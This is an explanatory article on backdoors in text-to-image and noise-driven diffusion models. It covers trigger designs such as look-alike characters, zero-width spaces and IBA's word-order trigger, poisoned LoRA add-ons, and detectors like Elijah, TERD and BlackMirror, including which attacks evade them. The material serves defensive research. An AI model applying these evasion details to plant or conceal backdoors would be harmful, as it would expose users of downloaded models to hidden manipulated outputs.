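# How visual inspection and feature analysis detect backdoors in diffusion image generators, and which backdoors they miss

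## How image generators are backdoored and what a detector must decide

A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, is the best-known text-to-image diffusion model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in such a model. The model works normally on ordinary input, but when the input contains a trigger (such as an odd character, a certain phrase or a pattern in the starting noise), it produces a target the attacker chose. The target may be a whole image, or only an object, a patch or a style within an image that otherwise follows the prompt.

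Two groups showed in late 2022 that this works. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, hid a backdoor in the part of Stable Diffusion that processes the prompt, and Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, hid one in a generator that takes no prompt. Later detectors all look for signs of an active trigger. A few examine only prompts and finished images. The rest measure something inside the network, such as its noise predictions, attention maps or neuron activity, each of which is tied to a particular stage of generation.

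### From noise to picture

Training starts from finished images. As Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, explain, the trainer takes a real image x₀ and mixes in Gaussian noise ε (independent random numbers from a bell curve) over many steps. The noisy image at step t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, when nothing of the image survives. A neural network receives xₜ and the step number and outputs a guess at ε. Training shrinks the average squared gap between the guess and the true noise.

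Generation reverses this process. The software starts with pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, subtracts part of that prediction, and repeats. Each repetition is called a denoising step. Early diffusion models took about 1,000 steps. Later methods skip most of them, and detection experiments commonly use 50. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this setting.

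Stable Diffusion has three main parts. The text encoder cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), pads the list to a fixed length and turns it into vectors of numbers. An image encoder and decoder translate between pixels and a much smaller grid, the latent, so that denoising costs less. The U-Net predicts the noise: it takes the noisy latent, the step number and the text vectors. At every step the sampler runs the U-Net once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and combines the two predictions as

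ε̃ = ε(∅) + s · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

where c is the encoded prompt, ∅ is the empty one and s, the guidance scale, is at least 1. Whatever difference the prompt makes to the prediction, the formula multiplies by s, and that goes for a trigger as much as for any other word.

The text reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each of them computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, the queries, has one row for each position in the image being generated. K and V, the keys and values, have one row for each token. The layer computes Q by multiplying the image features by a matrix learned in training, and computes K and V by multiplying the text vectors by two other learned matrices. The number d is the length of a query or key row, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with that length. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ is a table of scores with a row for each image position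 and a column for each token.

Softmax turns each row of that table into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results in that row. If a position has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying by V then gives that position a blend of the three tokens' values, with two thirds of it from the first token.

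A column of the same table shows how strongly each part of the image draws on one token. That column, arranged as a grid, is the token's cross-attention map. Wang and colleagues use maps of 16 by 16 cells, with a new set at each denoising step. For the prompt "blonde man with glass near beach", each word's map lines up with the thing it names. The encoder also adds start and end markers to the prompt, and researchers generally treat the end marker as a summary of the whole prompt.

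Softmax makes the attention weights at each position add up to 1, so a token can gain attention there only if other tokens lose it. A trigger that works by gaining attention therefore disturbs the maps of the other words around it. But a trigger can also change the picture through V, the values that the weights multiply, and then the maps may look normal.

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a transformer instead of a U-Net. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) is unusual in testing a detector on Stable Diffusion 3.5, as most published evidence comes from the U-Net versions.

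### How a backdoored model reaches its user

Few people can afford to train a large image model, so most build on one that someone else has released. Chou and colleagues picture a user who downloads a model from a public site, checks the quality of its images and accepts it if they are as good as described. The attacker therefore needs the model to perform normally without the trigger ("utility" in their terms) and to produce the target reliably with it ("specificity").

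Checking image quality is close to useless against a backdoor. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, measured an FID of 12.97 for clean Stable Diffusion and between 12.75 and 13.44 for eight backdoored versions, two of which scored slightly better than the clean model. Further training on clean data did not help much either. A backdoor that stamped a patch on images still worked after 10,000 more steps.

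Attackers can also distribute a backdoor in one component of a model or in a small add-on. Struppek and colleagues consider an attacker who alters only the text encoder and offers it under a web address that resembles the real one. The most common kind of add-on is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a file of extra weights that teaches a base model a new style or subject. According to *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), a single popular LoRA on the sharing platform Civitai can get hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads. A backdoored LoRA could therefore reach many people, but download counts don't show how many backdoored LoRAs exist.

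Someone also has to supply the trigger. Attackers can type it themselves, for instance to get pornographic images from a prompt that looks harmless enough to pass a filter. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a tool for improving prompts could insert the trigger without the user noticing. *When LoRA Betrays* uses a trigger that combines a common adjective with another harmless word, so a user could plausibly type it by chance. In all these cases, the model's owner may run thousands of prompts without seeing anything wrong.

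### Triggers in the starting noise

BadDiffusion, a 2022 attack by Chou and colleagues, targets image generators whose only input is noise, so the trigger has to go there. In the main illustration, a model that generates faces produces the same picture of a cat whenever the starting noise contains a faint pattern in the shape of eyeglasses.

*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) widened the range of triggers and targets. Its trigger is either an image, such as Hello Kitty, blended into all of the noise, or a small patch, such as a white square, placed in one corner. The target can be a single fixed picture or any image from a chosen class, whether or not the model normally generates that class. When the target is a class, the triggered images differ from one another, so a defender who looks only for copies of one picture will miss them.

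Unlike prompt triggers, noise triggers give a defender something definite to look for, because they change the average of the starting noise. That average is zero at every pixel in clean noise, but takes the shape of the trigger when one is present. The attacker must also control the noise, or the starting image when the task is to repair a damaged picture, and a person who types prompts into an ordinary image service controls neither.

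### Five attacks on the prompt

Most research on backdoors in text-to-image models concerns triggers in the prompt, and the same five attacks recur across tests. The table, based on a summary by Wang and colleagues, lists what a user would see in each attack and which part of the model the attacker altered.

| Attack | Trigger | How a triggered prompt looks | Altered part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Look-alike character | Normal; one letter comes from another alphabet | Text encoder |
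| VillanDiffusion | Word | "anonymous, a photography of a man" | LoRA add-on |
| BadT2I | Invisible character, or a short sentence | "motorbike parks under a tree", with an invisible character in front | U-Net |
| EvilEdit | Phrase | "a photo of tq dog sleeping" | Cross-attention weights in the U-Net |
| IBA | Sentence structure | "The child at table drew on big paper" | Text encoder |

Rickrolling, an attack by Struppek and colleagues, puts a backdoor in the generator's text encoder. The trigger can be a Cyrillic or Greek o, which looks the same as a Latin o but has a different character code, so the encoder treats it as a different input. A Cyrillic o in a prompt for boats on a lake can produce an image of the singer Rick Astley instead. The backdoor may replace the user's entire prompt with a hidden one or just add an attribute such as a style. Many generators use the same text encoder,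 so an altered encoder can bring the backdoor into other generators. Wang and colleagues moved one between three base models, and the trigger still worked in each.

*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) makes a trigger word in the prompt produce a fixed image without changing the text encoder, so a defender who inspects only the encoder will miss the backdoor. This attack best fits the assumption of trigger dominance, which is that a trigger determines the output regardless of the rest of the prompt.

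BadT2I, from Zhai and colleagues, is normally triggered by a zero-width space, an invisible character that the text encoder still reads. Its three forms add a patch to the corner of the image, swap one object for another (a dog becomes a cat), or add a style such as black-and-white photography. The object swap follows meaning rather than spelling, since a prompt for a puppy produced a kitten even though the word "puppy" was not used in the training. The patch is more reliable than the other two, appearing in up to 98.8% of triggered images, compared with at most 73% for the object swap and 75.7% for the style. Zhai and colleagues also made a version triggered by the ordinary sentence "I love diffusion", which works only when the whole sentence is at the start of the prompt.

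Early evidence suggests that a trigger's cross-attention maps might reveal a backdoor. With the patch target, the trigger's attention concentrated on the patch. With the dog-to-cat target, it concentrated on the nose, whiskers and ears, which distinguish a cat from a dog. With a style target, it spread over the whole picture, which is a much fainter signature.

EvilEdit is the smallest intervention of the five attacks. It changes 2.2% of the model's parameters and leaves performance on clean prompts intact, as Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) report in *EvilEdit*. A short trigger phrase makes the model replace one object, while the rest of the scene stays as the user described it. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) classes BadT2I and EvilEdit as more covert than the first two attacks, because their triggers disturb the network's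 internal activity less.

IBA's trigger is a particular word order in an otherwise natural sentence, with no odd token, and its designers meant it to escape detection. Dynamic Attention Analysis tested three earlier detectors at their set thresholds, and they caught almost none of the IBA prompts.

The target, meaning what the backdoor changes in the image, matters as much as where the trigger sits. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts targets into fixed images, object swaps, patches and styles, and notes that only fixed images make triggered outputs look alike. With the other three, the images vary about as much as clean ones do. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, includes a fifth kind of target, in which an extra object appears alongside everything the user asked for. An attack on an image classifier can only force a wrong label,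 but an attack on a generator can change the output in many more ways, so a detector built around one kind of target may be of little use against the others.

### What a detector has to decide

A defender may want to check whether a downloaded model contains a backdoor (model-level detection) or, before running a prompt, whether that prompt contains a trigger (input-level detection). Confirming one trigger shows that the model is backdoored, but even a thousand clean prompts can't rule out a backdoor, because the trigger may appear in the next prompt someone types.

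The model-level question is hard for text-to-image models because any character, word, phrase or sentence form could be the trigger. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to screen inputs instead. Screening doesn't require a search for the trigger, since the defender already has the suspect prompt, but the defender has to screen every prompt for as long as the model is in use. The paper also describes defences that act during training, but these require access to the training data and the training process, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have. *BackdoorDM* uses "model-level" differently, to refer to removing a backdoor rather than detecting one.

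A defender's measurements depend on their access to the model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights has white-box access and can read the model's internals, including attention maps, noise predictions and the activity of individual neurons. A defender with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, as a customer of an online image service does. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector designed for black-box access, which acts as a filter between users and the model. The company that runs the service usually has the weights, so it would use a black-box method mostly for convenience, while a customer has no other option.

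Most detectors give each prompt a suspicion score and flag the prompt if its score is above a threshold. For example, four triggered prompts might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean prompts might score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.65, the detector would flag three prompts, two triggered and one clean.

- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really contain a trigger: 2 out of 3, or 67%.
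- Recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags: 2 out of 4, or 50%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 57%.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes the detector flag one more triggered prompt and no more clean ones, and all three figures become 75%. At a threshold of 0.95, the detector flags nothing and its F1 score is zero, though the scores it assigns to the prompts have not changed.

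AUROC, which some papers call AUC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random triggered prompt has a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. The eight prompts make 16 such pairs, and the triggered prompt has the higher score in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 81%. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. A figure below 50% means that clean prompts tend to score higher than triggered ones.

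AUROC and F1 can differ greatly for the same detector in real tests. In their experiments with Dynamic Attention Analysis, Wang and colleagues also tested one of the detectors from T2IShield, an earlier system that analyzes attention maps, on prompts with the IBA trigger. Its AUROC was 94.12%, but its F1 score was 0.71%. The detector scored most triggered prompts above most clean ones, but its threshold was wrong for this attack, so hardly any triggered prompts crossed it. A defender with examples of IBA prompts could have moved the threshold and had a good detector, but defenders normally haven't seen the attack beforehand and would have caught almost nothing.

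## Looking at prompts, training pairs and generated images

Defenders can check prompts, training data or generated images for signs of a backdoor, by eye or with software, without examining the model's internals. How well this works depends much more on the attack than on whether a person or software does the inspection.

### Prompts

A reader can easily miss a character that looks like an ordinary letter, but software can identify it by its code in Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters. The Latin o is U+006F, while an Armenian letter that resembles it is U+0585. Wang and colleagues used that Armenian letter as a trigger when testing Dynamic Attention Analysis, and also used a Greek alpha (U+03B1) in place of a. Another trigger, the invisible zero-width space, is U+200B. A few lines of code can find all of these triggers by listing every character in an English prompt that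 a standard English keyboard doesn't produce.

The check also raises false alarms. Wang and colleagues used õ and á as triggers too, but both letters occur in ordinary names such as Camões and Málaga. The simple version of the check is useless for prompts in Greek or Russian.

Altering a prompt is less drastic than rejecting it. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to the prompt were highly effective at weakening backdoors. Lin and colleagues list four such changes: replacing look-alike characters with the Latin letters they imitate, making random character edits, substituting synonyms, and translating the prompt into Spanish. Any of these may break a trigger, but they don't show the defender whether there was one.

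Character checks can't detect triggers made of ordinary text. In tests by Li and colleagues, "latte" triggered VillanDiffusion and "beautiful cat" triggered EvilEdit. A careful reader might notice that some of their latte prompts are odd, such as "Candles flickered on the latte", but a prompt for a beautiful cat asleep by the fireplace would look ordinary.

Nobody appears to have published how often people detect triggers in prompts to image generators. The closest measurement is in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), which concerns language models. It showed 34 people five texts at a time and asked them to pick the one containing a trigger, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right up to 97.1% of the time when the trigger was a sentence that clashed with the text around it, but did worse than guessing when the trigger was the topic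 of the text. By analogy, people would probably notice "I love diffusion" in front of a prompt about a dog, but would probably miss IBA's word-order trigger. Real users have a harder task than these participants, who knew that one text in five contained a trigger.

A trigger can also be placed in the starting noise. In *UIBDiffusion*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider visible patterns such as a grey box or eyeglasses easy for a person to detect. That is plausible, but only if someone displays the noise, which ordinary image software doesn't do.

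### Training pairs

Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model can also inspect the training data, which for a text-to-image model consists of images with captions. Some attackers plant a backdoor by poisoning these pairs. BiBadDiff, one of the attacks in Lin and colleagues' benchmark, gives part of the training set the wrong captions, which a person going through the pairs would see.

Software can also check whether captions match their images by using CLIP, a text network and an image network trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well the picture and caption match. Builders of large datasets use CLIP scores to remove badly matched pairs, mostly to improve quality. The clean-label attack in *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at the computer-vision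 conference CVPR in 2026, keeps captions and images consistent, so a check for mismatches would miss it.

If the captions are fine, an inspector has to find something wrong with the images. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) tested this on poisoned data that make a model add a logo to its pictures. The attack has no trigger, so it isn't strictly a backdoor, but the inspection problem is the same. Participants, who knew that some images might have been manipulated, each saw 25 altered and 25 original images, one at a time, and decided whether each was fit for training. They flagged few of the altered images, but easily caught a cruder set in which the logo was just pasted on.

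GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, was given the same instructions. It rejected slightly more of the altered images than people did, but it rejected altered and original images at nearly the same rate, so it could hardly tell them apart. It did better when given several images at once and asked about the whole set. It then detected the repeated logo, and after finding it in one image, it kept finding it in later ones. Only the repetition makes the logo suspicious, since a logo on one mug is unremarkable. The evidence for this approach is a handful of examples, because giving GPT-4o many images at a time was too expensive for a full test.

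### Generated images

A backdoor is obvious in generated output when it produces a fixed image unrelated to the prompt, such as a picture of Rick Astley when the user asked for boats on a lake. But a small patch in a corner could pass for a watermark, a black-and-white photograph looks like a stylistic choice, and a cat in place of a dog looks like a common image-generator mistake.

CLIP scores, which measure how well a picture matches its prompt, show the same pattern. Li and colleagues found that the average score fell from 0.292 to 0.198 when VillanDiffusion replaced the entire image. With BadT2I, it fell from 0.3206 to 0.3203 when the attack added a patch, to 0.3190 when it applied a black-and-white style, and to 0.3046 when it swapped a dog for a cat. The score covers the whole picture, so changing a small part of it has little effect.

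Questions about particular details are more sensitive. In *BackdoorDM*, Lin and colleagues use GPT-4o to break a prompt into details, turn each into a yes-or-no question and answer it from the image. "Three black dogs" becomes questions about whether there is a dog, whether there are three and whether they are black. The score is the share of yes answers. For prompts containing the trigger, GPT-4o also answers a question about the attacker's target, and a separate score covers only the details unrelated to that target.

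| Attack | Target | Target appears | Rest of prompt kept | Clean prompt followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Cat for dog | 96.8% | 5.5% | 83.4% |
| EvilEdit | Cat for dog | 61.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| BadT2I | Cat for dog | 40.3% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| BadT2I | Patch | 99.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Rickrolling | Black and white | 96.3% | 65.9% | 86.2% |
| BadT2I | Black and white | 91.3% | 90.7% | 84.8% |

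The last column matters most to a defender. Even without a trigger, these models miss about one requested detail in six, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of a backdoor. EvilEdit's triggered pictures keep 85.3% of the rest of the prompt, no worse than its clean pictures, so an inspector who counted errors would find almost no evidence except the cat. Rickrolling's cat is much easier to catch because this version of the attack discards nearly everything else the user asked for.

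*BackdoorDM* gives GPT-4o the target in advance and uses it to measure how well an attack works, so these figures are not detection rates. They also depend on which model checks the images. A standard image classifier found the target in only 37.1% of EvilEdit's pictures, while GPT-4o found it in 61.1%.

Human judges have also been told what to look for. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) reports 48,000 human judgements of pictures from generators that build an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. For each scenario, people viewed 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images in random order and answered a question such as "Does this image show the anarchy symbol?" The study used their answers to check an automated judge, Google's Gemini. The answers show that people can confirm a target somebody has named, but no published study seems to have measured how often people notice a patch,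 a swapped object or a style that nobody has told them about.

### An image-language model that doesn't know the target

BlackMirror, the detector that Li and colleagues published in 2026, addresses that harder question. It needs only the prompt and the generated images, so it works with black-box access, but it assumes that the backdoor's target is an object, a patch or a style.

BlackMirror compares the objects in a prompt with those in the generated image. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. An image-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, lists the objects in the image several times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists. Suppose a triggered prompt describes a dog on a bed near a window, and the image shows a cat, a bed, a window and a lamp. The comparison then finds two objects that weren't in the prompt (the cat and the lamp) and one that is missing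 from the image (the dog).

BlackMirror then checks which of these differences persist. It removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, here the bed or the window, and generates five new pictures. The lamp will probably be gone from some of them, but the cat will stay if a backdoor put it there. BlackMirror queries the image-language model on whether each picture contains a cat, and applies softmax to the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" to get p, the probability of a yes. The cat's stability score is the average of p over the five pictures. For the missing dog, the score is the average of 1 − p. BlackMirror flags the prompt if any object scores above 0.999. For patches and styles, the query is whether part of the picture looks pasted in, or whether the unrequested style is still there.

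Across eight combinations of attack and target, BlackMirror caught 95.4% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 15.1% of clean ones, for an average F1 score of 89.5%. Without the second stage, it flagged 93.1% of clean prompts, because nearly every picture contains something the prompt didn't mention.

Asking Qwen2.5-VL directly worked much less well, with an average F1 score of 69.3%, and only 54.4% for patches and 56.9% for styles. Half the prompts in this test contained triggers, so flagging every prompt would score 67%. The image-language model alone was therefore little better on average than flagging everything, and most of BlackMirror's success comes from checking whether a difference persists. UFID, which also generates several images but compares them with one another, averaged 72.3%.

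Several of BlackMirror's false positive rates are consistent with tests on only about 25 to 32 clean prompts per attack (10.34% is 3 out of 29), so gaps of a few points between attacks mean little. Detection also varied with the target. BlackMirror caught 90% of BadT2I's prompts when a cat replaced a dog, but only 52% when a bike replaced a motorbike, possibly because its instructions treat two objects as the same if one is a typical instance of the other. Li and colleagues didn't test BlackMirror against IBA. Removing objects from a prompt changes its structure, which might switch off a word-order trigger before BlackMirror could confirm it.

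A backdoored model can also produce images that match their prompts. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that changes only features the prompt leaves open. For example, a doctor of any age or sex would match a prompt that asks only for a doctor. The planted features became four to eight times as common, but an inspector would have to tally them across many images to see the shift. *AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for detecting and removing such planted biases.

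### Trying every possible trigger

Inspecting pictures helps only once somebody has used the trigger, so a defender who doesn't have a suspect prompt must happen on one.

The text encoder in the early versions of Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP and has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens. Of these, 512 stand for single bytes (256 bytes, each with and without an end-of-word mark), 48,894 for longer pieces of text, and 2 for the start and end markers. Suppose the defender generates one picture for each token, at 3.18 seconds a picture:

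49,408 × 3.18 seconds ≈ 157,000 seconds ≈ 44 hours

That is a long weekend on one graphics card. But the trigger may be two tokens long, and then the defender has to try every ordered pair:

49,408² × 3.18 seconds ≈ 7.8 billion seconds ≈ 246 years

The search takes even longer on slower hardware. *T2IShield* (2024) reports 14.03 seconds per picture on an RTX 3080 graphics card. At that rate, trying every token would take 8 days, and trying every pair would take about 1,085 years. A thousand cards running at the faster speed would get through the pairs in three months, but would need about 12,000 years for sequences of three tokens.

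Even the 44-hour search can miss triggers. "Mignneko", one of the trigger words in Wang and colleagues' tests, is several tokens long, so a search of single tokens would miss it. BadT2I's zero-width space turns a dog into a cat only if the prompt mentions a dog, and it did so just 40.3% of the time in Lin and colleagues' test, so one picture per token isn't enough. The search would also miss IBA's trigger, because it is a word order rather than a token.

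The defender also needs a way to examine 49,408 pictures. BlackMirror takes about 25 seconds per prompt, including the time to generate extra pictures, so checking the whole vocabulary would take about 15 days. If it wrongly flagged 15.1% of harmless tokens, as it did with clean prompts, it would raise roughly 7,500 false alarms, and someone would have to separate these from what might be a single real trigger.

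## Elijah: recovering a trigger hidden in the starting noise

An unknown trigger is much easier to find in the starting noise than in a prompt. A search has to try a prompt's separate tokens one after another, but it can adjust all the numbers that make up the noise at once, a little at a time. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these numbers. Researchers call searching the noise this way trigger inversion. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) presented the first detector that uses it on diffusion models.

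Elijah tests whole models for backdoors. The defender needs white-box access and other models for comparison, but no training images or knowledge of the attack.

### Why a noise trigger changes the predictions

Adding a trigger r to clean noise moves the average of the noise from zero to r. The target picture doesn't contain r, so the model has to get rid of it somewhere between the first denoising step and the last. What the model removes at each step depends on its own noise prediction, so its predictions on triggered noise have to include part of the trigger. An and colleagues call this a distribution shift and write it as

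(average prediction with the trigger) − (average prediction without it) = λₜ · r

where λₜ is a scale that depends on the step t. Steps count down from T, usually 1,000, to zero. At the first denoising step the input is pure noise, and the average prediction without a trigger is close to zero. With a trigger, the average prediction should therefore be a fainter copy of the trigger itself. Elijah assumes a scale of 0.5, so if the trigger adds 0.8 to a pixel, the average prediction there should be about 0.4.

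An and colleagues picked 0.5 by trying values from 0 to 1 on a subset of their models. Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, later worked out what the scale ought to be. During training the attacker mixes in a bit more of the trigger at every step, and the model has to take the same amount out again when it generates. For the BadDiffusion attack, their formula simplifies to

λₜ = √(1 − aₜ) / (1 + √αₜ)

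Here aₜ is the share that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as training adds noise to an image, and αₜ is aₜ divided by aₜ₋₁. With the noise schedule Truong and Le used, λ is 1/1.99, about 0.50, at the first denoising step and falls to about 0.005 at the last. So Elijah's value is right for BadDiffusion at the one step Elijah examines. The formula doesn't contain r, so a defender can use it while still looking for r.

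### From a candidate trigger to a verdict

Elijah starts with a candidate trigger τ made of random values between 0 and 1. It adds τ to a batch of clean noise, runs the network once and computes

loss(τ) = ‖average of M(ε + τ, T) − λτ‖

where M is the network's noise prediction, ε is clean noise, T is the first denoising step and the double bars measure the overall size of the difference. It then adjusts τ to make the loss smaller, and repeats this up to 100 times.

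A low loss doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. A candidate of all zeros would also have a loss near zero, and the search returns a candidate for every model, clean or not. Elijah therefore adds the candidate to fresh noise, generates 16 pictures and takes two measurements.

- The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of pictures. Despite the name, a low score means that the pictures are alike.
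- The total-variation loss adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for grainy pictures and low for smooth ones.

A backdoored model should produce the same recognisable picture 16 times, which makes both numbers low. A clean model has never learned to handle shifted noise, so it usually produces poor pictures that differ from one another.

Finally, Elijah classifies the model as clean or backdoored. If the defender has some backdoored models as examples, Elijah trains a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. The examples don't have to come from the same attack as the model under test. If the defender has only clean models, Elijah sets a threshold that 5% of them score below and flags any model that scores below it.

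### Near-perfect at first, much worse in some retests

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. The backdoors came from BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, which can hide triggers in noise as well as in prompts. The test covered three types of model:

- standard diffusion models (DDPM);
- score-based models (NCSN), which estimate how to change a noisy picture to make it more like a real one;
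- latent diffusion models (LDM), such as Stable Diffusion.

It also covered 13 samplers, the rules for getting from one denoising step to the next.

The random forest classified every model correctly in five of the seven groups of results. In the other two, its accuracy was 98.36%, which would match one mistake in 61 models. When detection relied on clean models alone, accuracy was 92% to 100% with the uniformity score and 96% to 100% with the total-variation loss. Elijah also detected square triggers from 3 to 9 pixels wide, and it worked whether the attacker poisoned 5% or 90% of the training data.

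These results date from 2023 and appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024. They come from small generators that made either 32-by-32-pixel pictures of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) or faces of at most 256 by 256 pixels (CelebA-HQ).

Four groups have since retested Elijah while presenting their own detectors, with conflicting results. *DADet* (Yu, Ding and colleagues) largely confirmed the original figures, with recall between 96% and 100% for all three attacks when the trigger was a stop sign. *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) measured 100% accuracy against BadDiffusion and against TrojDiff with a fixed target picture, but only 62% and 50% for two groups of models with VillanDiffusion backdoors.

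The other two retests went worse. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that Elijah caught 52% of the models with BadDiffusion backdoors and flagged every model in the TrojDiff test, including the clean ones. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) measured 28% accuracy for Elijah against VillanDiffusion, even with simple triggers such as a white box. Two thirds of the models in that test had backdoors, so flagging every model would have scored 67%.

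All four groups had a reason to want a weak baseline, but Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that Elijah often fails to recover a working trigger. Its recovered triggers made the model produce the target 56% of the time for BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10, and never more than 12% of the time for VillanDiffusion. If the recovered trigger doesn't activate the backdoor, the 16 pictures can't show the target, and the two measurements provide little evidence of a backdoor.

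In one group of VillanDiffusion models, Elijah's detection accuracy was 100%, although none of the triggers it recovered produced the target image. The random forest must have picked up some other difference between clean and backdoored models. A defender in that position has no image to confirm the warning and can't tell whether the same difference will appear in the next model.

### Checking the noise directly

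A defender who already has the suspect noise doesn't need to recover a trigger. Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *DisDet*, just measure how far the noise departs from Gaussian noise. Their detector sorts the values into 50 bins and compares the counts with those of clean noise, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i))

P(i) is the share of suspect values in bin i, and Q(i) is the share of clean values. The result is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more.

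Two samples of clean noise also differ slightly by chance, so DisDet sets its threshold at the average clean score plus three standard deviations. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.031 + 3 × 0.012 = 0.067, and 99.8% of clean noise passes. TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger scored 0.183 on average and BadDiffusion's eyeglasses trigger scored 0.269. DisDet caught every sample of both. Sui and colleagues also tested a trigger that closely resembles Gaussian noise, and it passed DisDet's check at least 99.8% of the time.

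DisDet takes little compute because it doesn't run the model, but few defenders can use it. It checks one noise sample at a time and can't determine whether a model has a backdoor. A company that generates the starting noise itself also has little use for it, because its customers can't alter the noise.

### Better ways to recover the trigger

Mo and colleagues designed TERD to recover triggers without guessing a scale. They begin with a formula that covers all three attacks:

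xₜ = A · x₀ + B · ε + C · r

where xₜ is the noisy picture at step t, x₀ is the target, ε is clean noise and r is the trigger. A and B follow from the model's ordinary noise schedule, which the defender knows. The attacker chooses C, which is 0 for the finished picture and 1 for pure noise. The amount of trigger in the network's prediction also depends on the attack, so the defender doesn't know that either.

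TERD gets rid of this second unknown by subtraction. It adds the same candidate trigger to two noise samples, ε₁ and ε₂, and subtracts the true noise from each prediction. With the right trigger, both remainders contain the same unknown multiple of r, which cancels when TERD subtracts one from the other. The loss is

loss(r) = ‖(M₁ − ε₁) − (M₂ − ε₂)‖ − w · ‖r‖

where M₁ and M₂ are the two predictions and w is a small weight. The last term rewards larger triggers, which stops the search from settling on all zeros.

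The target picture is unknown too, so TERD works in two stages. The first makes a rough estimate of the trigger using inputs close to pure noise, where so little of the target picture remains that random values can replace it. The second uses that estimate to generate a picture in 10 steps, then treats the picture as the target and refines the trigger. The search took 11 to 24 minutes on an A100 graphics card, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train the models. For TrojDiff, the distance between the recovered trigger and the real one was 4.3 with TERD and 22.6 with Elijah. The improvement was smaller for BadDiffusion, where the distance was 20.7 with TERD and 32.9 with Elijah.

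Elijah's fixed scale probably doesn't explain why it missed half of the BadDiffusion models in Mo and colleagues' test. They blame some of Elijah's failures on this scale, which they describe as a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. But with the usual noise schedule, their formula gives about 0.50 for BadDiffusion at the first step, which matches Elijah's scale.

Truong and Le's alternative explanation is that Elijah uses only one denoising step. Their detector, PureDiffusion, keeps Elijah's basic loss but applies it at steps drawn at random from the first 50, using the right λ for each. A wrong candidate might fit the expected shift at one step but is less likely to fit it at many. Including later steps would add little, because λ shrinks towards zero, and would take much longer to compute. With 50 steps, recovering a trigger takes about 40 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics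 card.

PureDiffusion then refines the candidate with a second loss, which compares two noise samples much as TERD does. In Truong and Le's tests, the multi-step loss alone found triggers that produced the target 93% of the time but were rather unlike the real ones (a distance of 29.8). The two-sample loss alone found triggers that were closer to the real ones (19.3) but worked only 73% of the time. Using the two losses in sequence found triggers that worked 93% of the time, at a distance of 18.3.

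The formula for λ differs between attacks, which is a problem for a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect. For TrojDiff, it also includes a blending strength that the attacker chooses. Truong and Le suggest that a defender who can't read the noise schedule plant a known trigger in a copy of the model and measure λ there. This works because λ doesn't depend on the trigger, but the defender still has to decide which attack to imitate.

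### Judging the trigger, the pictures or both

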